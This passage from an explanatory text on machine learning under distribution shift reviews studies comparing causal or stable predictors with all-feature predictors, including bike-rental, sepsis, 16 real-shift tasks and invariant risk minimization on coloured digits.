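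## Experiments that compare the two kinds of predictor

In the illness example, the equations determine how large a shift must be before the stable predictor does better. Real data don't come with such equations, so researchers fit both kinds of predictor in one environment and compare their errors in others. The result depends on how much the environments differ and on whether the features researchers call stable are in fact stable.

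### Bike rentals in four seasons

In their 2019 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted the number of bikes rented per hour from the weather. They had 17,379 hourly records from two years, with temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. They treated the four seasons as environments. They trained on 80% of the data from one season, tested on the remaining 20% and on all the data from the other three seasons, and repeated this 100 times for each training season. Both models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The unstable model used all the features, and the stable one used only humidity and wind speed.

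| Mean squared error (square root of rentals) | Unstable model | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Training season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, highest minus lowest | 105 | 35 |

The unstable model was more accurate on average, even in new seasons, but much less consistent. The stable model had the lower maximum error among the shifts tested. Mean squared error cannot be negative, so the unstable model's highest error was at least 105. The stable model's highest error can exceed its average by no more than its range, so it was at most 58 + 35 = 93.

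There were only 12 such shifts, since each of the four training seasons has three others to test on, and the 100 repetitions changed only the training sample. The stable model also had an advantage, because an algorithm selected its features, humidity and wind speed, using held-out data from all four seasons, including the test seasons. The algorithm returned different subsets under different settings, and the researchers kept the one that predicted best on a further held-out sample. With one of the statistical tests they tried, the algorithm always returned all the features.

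Subbaswamy and colleagues also doubted that the data contain a stable relation, because every estimator they tried gave erratic results. They concluded that the mechanism behind the rentals probably varies. For instance, people may cycle to work in one season and for pleasure in another. Some of the unstable model's errors may have a simpler cause, which is that a random forest trained on winter data treats a hot summer day like the warmest days in its training data. It can therefore fail in summer even if temperature affects rentals in the same way all year.

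### Simulated hospitals for sepsis

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) created environments that differ in only one mechanism. They used records of 278,947 emergency department visits to one hospital, of which 2.3% involved sepsis (2.1% according to the appendix). The features were age, gender, vital signs and blood lactate. Doctors did not order a lactate test in 89% of visits. They order one more often when a patient has sepsis, so knowing whether a test was ordered helps to predict the disease, but how much it helps depends on the hospital's policy.

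The researchers estimated how sepsis affects the odds that a patient is tested, replaced that effect with each of 100 other values, and reweighted the patients in the test set to imitate a hospital with each value. For example, if the imitated hospital tests patients with sepsis half as often, each patient with sepsis who has a test result counts half as much, and those without one count more. The log odds ratio ranged from −6, where sepsis divides the odds of being tested by about 400, to 8, where it multiplies them by about 3,000.

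The experiment compared four logistic regression models. One was unstable and used all the features, and the other three were stable, one from each level. The level 1 model left out everything about lactate. The level 2 model gave more weight to patients whose testing status was unusual for people like them, which removes the association between sepsis and testing. The level 3 model came from the algorithm that searches for the least favourable environment.

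Under the Brier score, the level 3 model had the best worst-case risk and a nearly constant risk, including when the researchers changed the rest of the testing policy. But its worst case was only slightly better than that of the level 2 model, which performed noticeably better at hospitals that test patients with sepsis more often than others. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest that the level 2 model might be preferable on average. Under log loss, the level 3 model was worse than the level 2 model and was no longer minimax. The researchers had expected this, since which model is minimax depends on the loss.

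All three stable models beat the unstable one once the log odds ratio fell below 1. At that point, sepsis still multiplies the odds of a test by 2.7, so the relation only has to weaken, not disappear or reverse, for the unstable model to fall behind.

The differences are small in absolute terms. The plotted Brier scores lie between about 0.010 and 0.020, and predicting a 2.3% risk for everyone would score 0.022. The minimax algorithm was sensitive to its settings and started from the level 2 model's weights, which may partly explain why the two models performed similarly.

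The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers assumed the causal graph and then changed only the mechanism that the stable models guard against. A real second hospital would also differ in its patients, equipment and recording habits. The 100 policies also don't resemble a sample of real ones, because no hospital would deliberately avoid testing patients with sepsis. The experiment shows that the models behave as the theory predicts under this type of shift, but it doesn't measure how often such shifts happen.

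### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares predictors under real rather than simulated shifts. It uses 16 tasks with data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a categorical outcome and separate training and test environments, called domains. In the diabetes task, for example, people are split into domains by race.

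Since nobody knows the true causal graphs, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. For diabetes, these features include education and former smoking. The *arguably causal* features also include plausible causes, even those that the outcome may influence in return. Obesity is one example, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task.

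| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

For each group of features, they trained many kinds of model, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, and selected the best on validation data from the training domain. The main results cover about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, predictors with all the features were the most accurate in both the training domain and the new one, within the margin of error. Predictors with arguably causal features likewise did better than those with only causal features in all 16.

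In seven tasks, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than predictors that used all the features. They lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where the causal predictor simply predicted the more common outcome.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Predictors that used only these features did no better in the training domain than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

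To check whether errors in sorting the features could explain the results, Nastl and Hardt added or removed single features and also tried 500 random subsets for each task. The conclusions held in every task except predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. In that task, removing the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new domain. The skill clearly affects the answer, so the fragile feature in this task was causal.

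### Mild shifts or unsuitable features

One explanation for these results is that the shifts were mild. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations in which causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. If all 16 real shifts fell inside the crossover interval, the unstable predictor would outperform the stable one in every case, and the theory about arbitrarily strong shifts would still hold.

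The other explanation is that the causal features did not provide a good stable predictor. Their relation to the outcome is stable only if they include all the relevant causes, and five features out of 7,491 are unlikely to do so. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. The accuracy of such a predictor changes whenever the outcome becomes more or less common. If 12% of people have a disease in the training domain and 17% in the new one, predicting no disease for everyone is 88% accurate in the first and 83% accurate in the second.

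Predictors that used all the features often lost less accuracy than those that used only causal features, although both were tested on the same people. This suggests that causes were missing or that the outcome's mechanism changed. Otherwise, the causal predictors could have lost accuracy only because the new domain contained harder cases. The results for anti-causal features also fit this explanation, because an effect of the outcome can reflect a change that the recorded causes miss, as in the earlier example of a new strain. However, the same people can be harder cases for one predictor than for another, so harder cases remain a possible explanation for the difference in accuracy loss.

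The arguably causal groups are probably more complete, but in some tasks they contain almost every feature (39 of 40 in the sepsis task), so comparing them with the full set cannot show much.

Refitting the predictors on data from the new domain could separate the two explanations, which accuracy there cannot do. If the causal features have a stable relation to the outcome, refitting the causal predictor should hardly improve it. A large improvement would show that the relation had changed. For the predictor that uses all the features, the improvement from refitting would measure its regret, and therefore how severe the shift was for it. The existing evidence supports the second explanation more directly, because the causal predictor barely used its features in nearly half the tasks.

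Nastl and Hardt offer another reason why using all the features may work. They argue that if every domain is a reweighted version of the others, the classifier with the lowest error in one domain also has the lowest error in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the outcome. In the illness example, reweighting patients can turn a hospital with k = 1 into one with k = −1, and the best rule changes completely.

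Later results on real data are less uniform. In the 2025 intensive-care and gene-activity studies described earlier, anchor regression's performance relative to ordinary training depended on the shift. However, neither study compares using only causal features with using all features.

### Learned invariance

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that try to find stable relations automatically by comparing several training domains. In the eight tasks with enough domains, none of these methods did better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. The best known of these methods is *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM looks for a transformation of the features, called a representation, for which the same final prediction rule is optimal in every training environment. Among those representations, it chooses the one with the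 lowest average training risk.

Meeting the condition in training does not guarantee that a predictor is stable. Suppose that the training hospitals in the illness example have k = 1 and k = 2, and that the representation is a single weighted sum f = aC + bS. The condition then requires that no rescaling of f reduces the risk at either hospital, which means that the average of (Y − f)f must be zero at both:

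a + 2bk − a² − 2abk − b²(2k² + 1) = 0 for k = 1 and k = 2

The stable predictor C satisfies this, and so does (S − C)/2, which has a risk of 1.5 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second. If 60% of the training patients come from the second hospital, the average risk of (S − C)/2 is 0.9, compared with 1 for C, so IRM selects (S − C)/2. But its risk is 3.5 at k = 0 and 6.5 at k = −1, much higher than the 1.5 and 3.5 of the ordinary fitted rule, (C + S)/2.

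As in the earlier example of equal training risks, a third hospital with a different k would rule this predictor out, because the condition is quadratic in k.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for classification. In its model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while d changeable features have a relation that varies. The observed data are a function of all these features. If this function is linear and training data are unlimited, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more than d training environments, apart from some degenerate cases. With d or fewer, its optimal solution typically uses the changeable features, because doing so lowers the training risk and still satisfies IRM's condition. A photograph can have thousands of changeable features,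 and few developers have data from thousands of environments.

When the function is not linear, having more than d environments is not enough. In practice, IRM penalizes violations of the condition instead of enforcing it exactly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the best stable one inside a region containing almost all training cases, and like the ordinary unstable one outside it. With 1,000 changeable features, the share of training cases outside the region can be below one in a trillion, so the penalty is tiny and no realistic sample would reveal the problem. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all cases fall outside the region. If the changeable features' relation to the label has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong in more than 97% of cases.

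The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's criterion, not that training will produce it. Covering the range of possible environments in training can prevent the failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ordinary training to do just as well in that case.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also object, in their 2022 paper, that IRM does not identify which mechanisms differ between the training environments, so a developer cannot easily tell which new hospitals the predictor is safe for. With a causal graph, the developer specifies the possible changes in advance, although the graph may be wrong.

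### Sample size and coloured digits

These results assume unlimited data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of cases needed by IRM and by ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the pooled data.

If environments differ only in how often feature values occur, and the outcome relates to the features in the same way in each, ordinary training and IRM approach the same predictor. Both need a number of cases proportional to 1/ν² to come within ν of the lowest achievable risk, and Ahuja and colleagues find that neither is clearly better. If some features are effects of the outcome, or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training remains biased away from the stable predictor however much data it receives. IRM can come within a distance proportional to √ε of the stable predictor with a number of cases proportional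 to 1/ε², where ε is how much violation of IRM's condition the developer tolerates. By this bound, halving the distance takes 16 times as many cases.

The guarantee covers linear and polynomial models and requires the number of environments to grow with the number of features. This requirement agrees with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues for linear models.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on a standard artificial problem, in which a model sees a coloured handwritten digit and predicts whether it is 5 or higher. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a rule based on the digit's shape is right at most 75% of the time. They coloured the digits so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A rule based on colour alone is therefore right 85% of the time across the two training environments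 and 10% in the test environment.

Ordinary training did poorly in the test environment at every sample size from 1,000 to 60,000, and IRM did much better. In another version, where a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM had an error rate of 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ordinary training. In a version where the label's relation to the image stayed the same, neither method was clearly better.

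### Variation among the training environments

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ordinary training can also become more stable if its training environments differ more. They trained several methods on the coloured digits with two pairs of training environments. The table shows accuracy for ordinary training and the two versions of IRM they list.

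| Share of cases where colour disagrees with the label, in training | Method | Accuracy where 10% disagree | Accuracy where 90% disagree (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | Ordinary training | 83.6% | 28.3% |
| 10% and 20% | IRM | 85.2% | 15.2% |
| 10% and 20% | IRM-Ω | 58.2% | 42.8% |
| 10% and 50% | Ordinary training | 76.3% | 49.5% |
| 10% and 50% | IRM | 63.8% | 57.4% |
| 10% and 50% | IRM-Ω | 58.3% | 50.1% |

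The more varied pair raised the accuracy of ordinary training in the unseen environment from 28.3% to 49.5%, but lowered it somewhat where colour is informative. With the less varied pair, one version of IRM did better than ordinary training in the unseen environment and the other did worse, although Ahuja and colleagues had found a clear advantage for IRM with the same colour settings. IRM's performance evidently depends a great deal on how researchers implement and tune it.

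Zheng and Teng attribute the improvement to the size of the shift between the training environments and describe the relationship as linear, but a calculation suggests a threshold. In the pooled training data, colour disagrees with the label in 15% of cases for the first pair and 30% for the second, while shape disagrees in 25%. When the two clues conflict, the most accurate rule follows colour for the first pair and shape for the second. If colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in one environment, the best rule switches to shape when the rate in the other passes 40%. With unlimited data, ordinary training on the second pair should reach 75% accuracy in every environment. The model actually reached 49.5%, which is no better than guessing, so training on finite data still left it dependent on colour.

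The second pair also includes a null environment, where colour disagrees with the label half the time and so carries no information about it. (Zheng and Teng describe colour as independent of the label at 100%, but by the dataset's definition it is then completely reversed.) As in the illness example, adding an environment without the changeable relation may matter more than variation itself.

Their regression experiment does not isolate the effect of variation either. It resembles the illness example with k = 1 in every hospital, but the variance of the test's noise differs between hospitals. In one dataset the variances are 1, 2 and 3, and in the other they run from 1 to 30. Least squares on the pooled data gives the test a weight of 1/(1 + average variance), which is 0.33 for the first dataset and 0.06 for the second. Thirty identical hospitals with a variance of 15.5 would give the same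 weight as the second dataset, so the fitted rule approaches the stable predictor because the test is noisier on average, not because the hospitals differ.

The paper also supports its argument with theoretical bounds, which require at least 2e^α + 1 environments, where α limits how much any two training distributions diverge. For α = 3, the minimum is 42. Zheng and Teng did not enforce this requirement in their experiments. They used only synthetic data and acknowledge that real data rarely satisfy their assumption about causes.

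### Strong shifts in real data

A proper test of the worst-case claim needs environments where the changeable relation disappears or reverses, and recorded features whose relation to the outcome stays the same. The coloured digits have both, but only because researchers chose the colours. The sepsis experiment has real patients but simulated policies. The bike data have real shifts, and the stable model had the lower maximum error, but the mechanism behind the rentals probably changed too.

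None of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks favours causal features, but other tasks might. If the 16 were independent random draws from all similar problems, causal features could still win in up to 17% of those problems, at 95% confidence. Several tasks use the same survey, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger. Each task also compares the predictors under only one division into training and test domains. The highest risk seen in a few environments can only underestimate a predictor's worst-case risk, so no benchmark can prove that an unstable predictor is safe under every shift.

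Nastl and Hardt say that those who recommend causal methods should provide real datasets where the methods succeed. They suggest two medical problems where this might happen. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, the original purpose of the project with the asthma rule. A direct test would require data on what happens to high-risk asthmatic patients who stay at home, and doctors have good reason not to leave such patients at home to collect it. The other is predicting deaths in a hospital before and after it replaces its clinical information system. The replacement can change how staff record many features at once, but staff still know which patients died.
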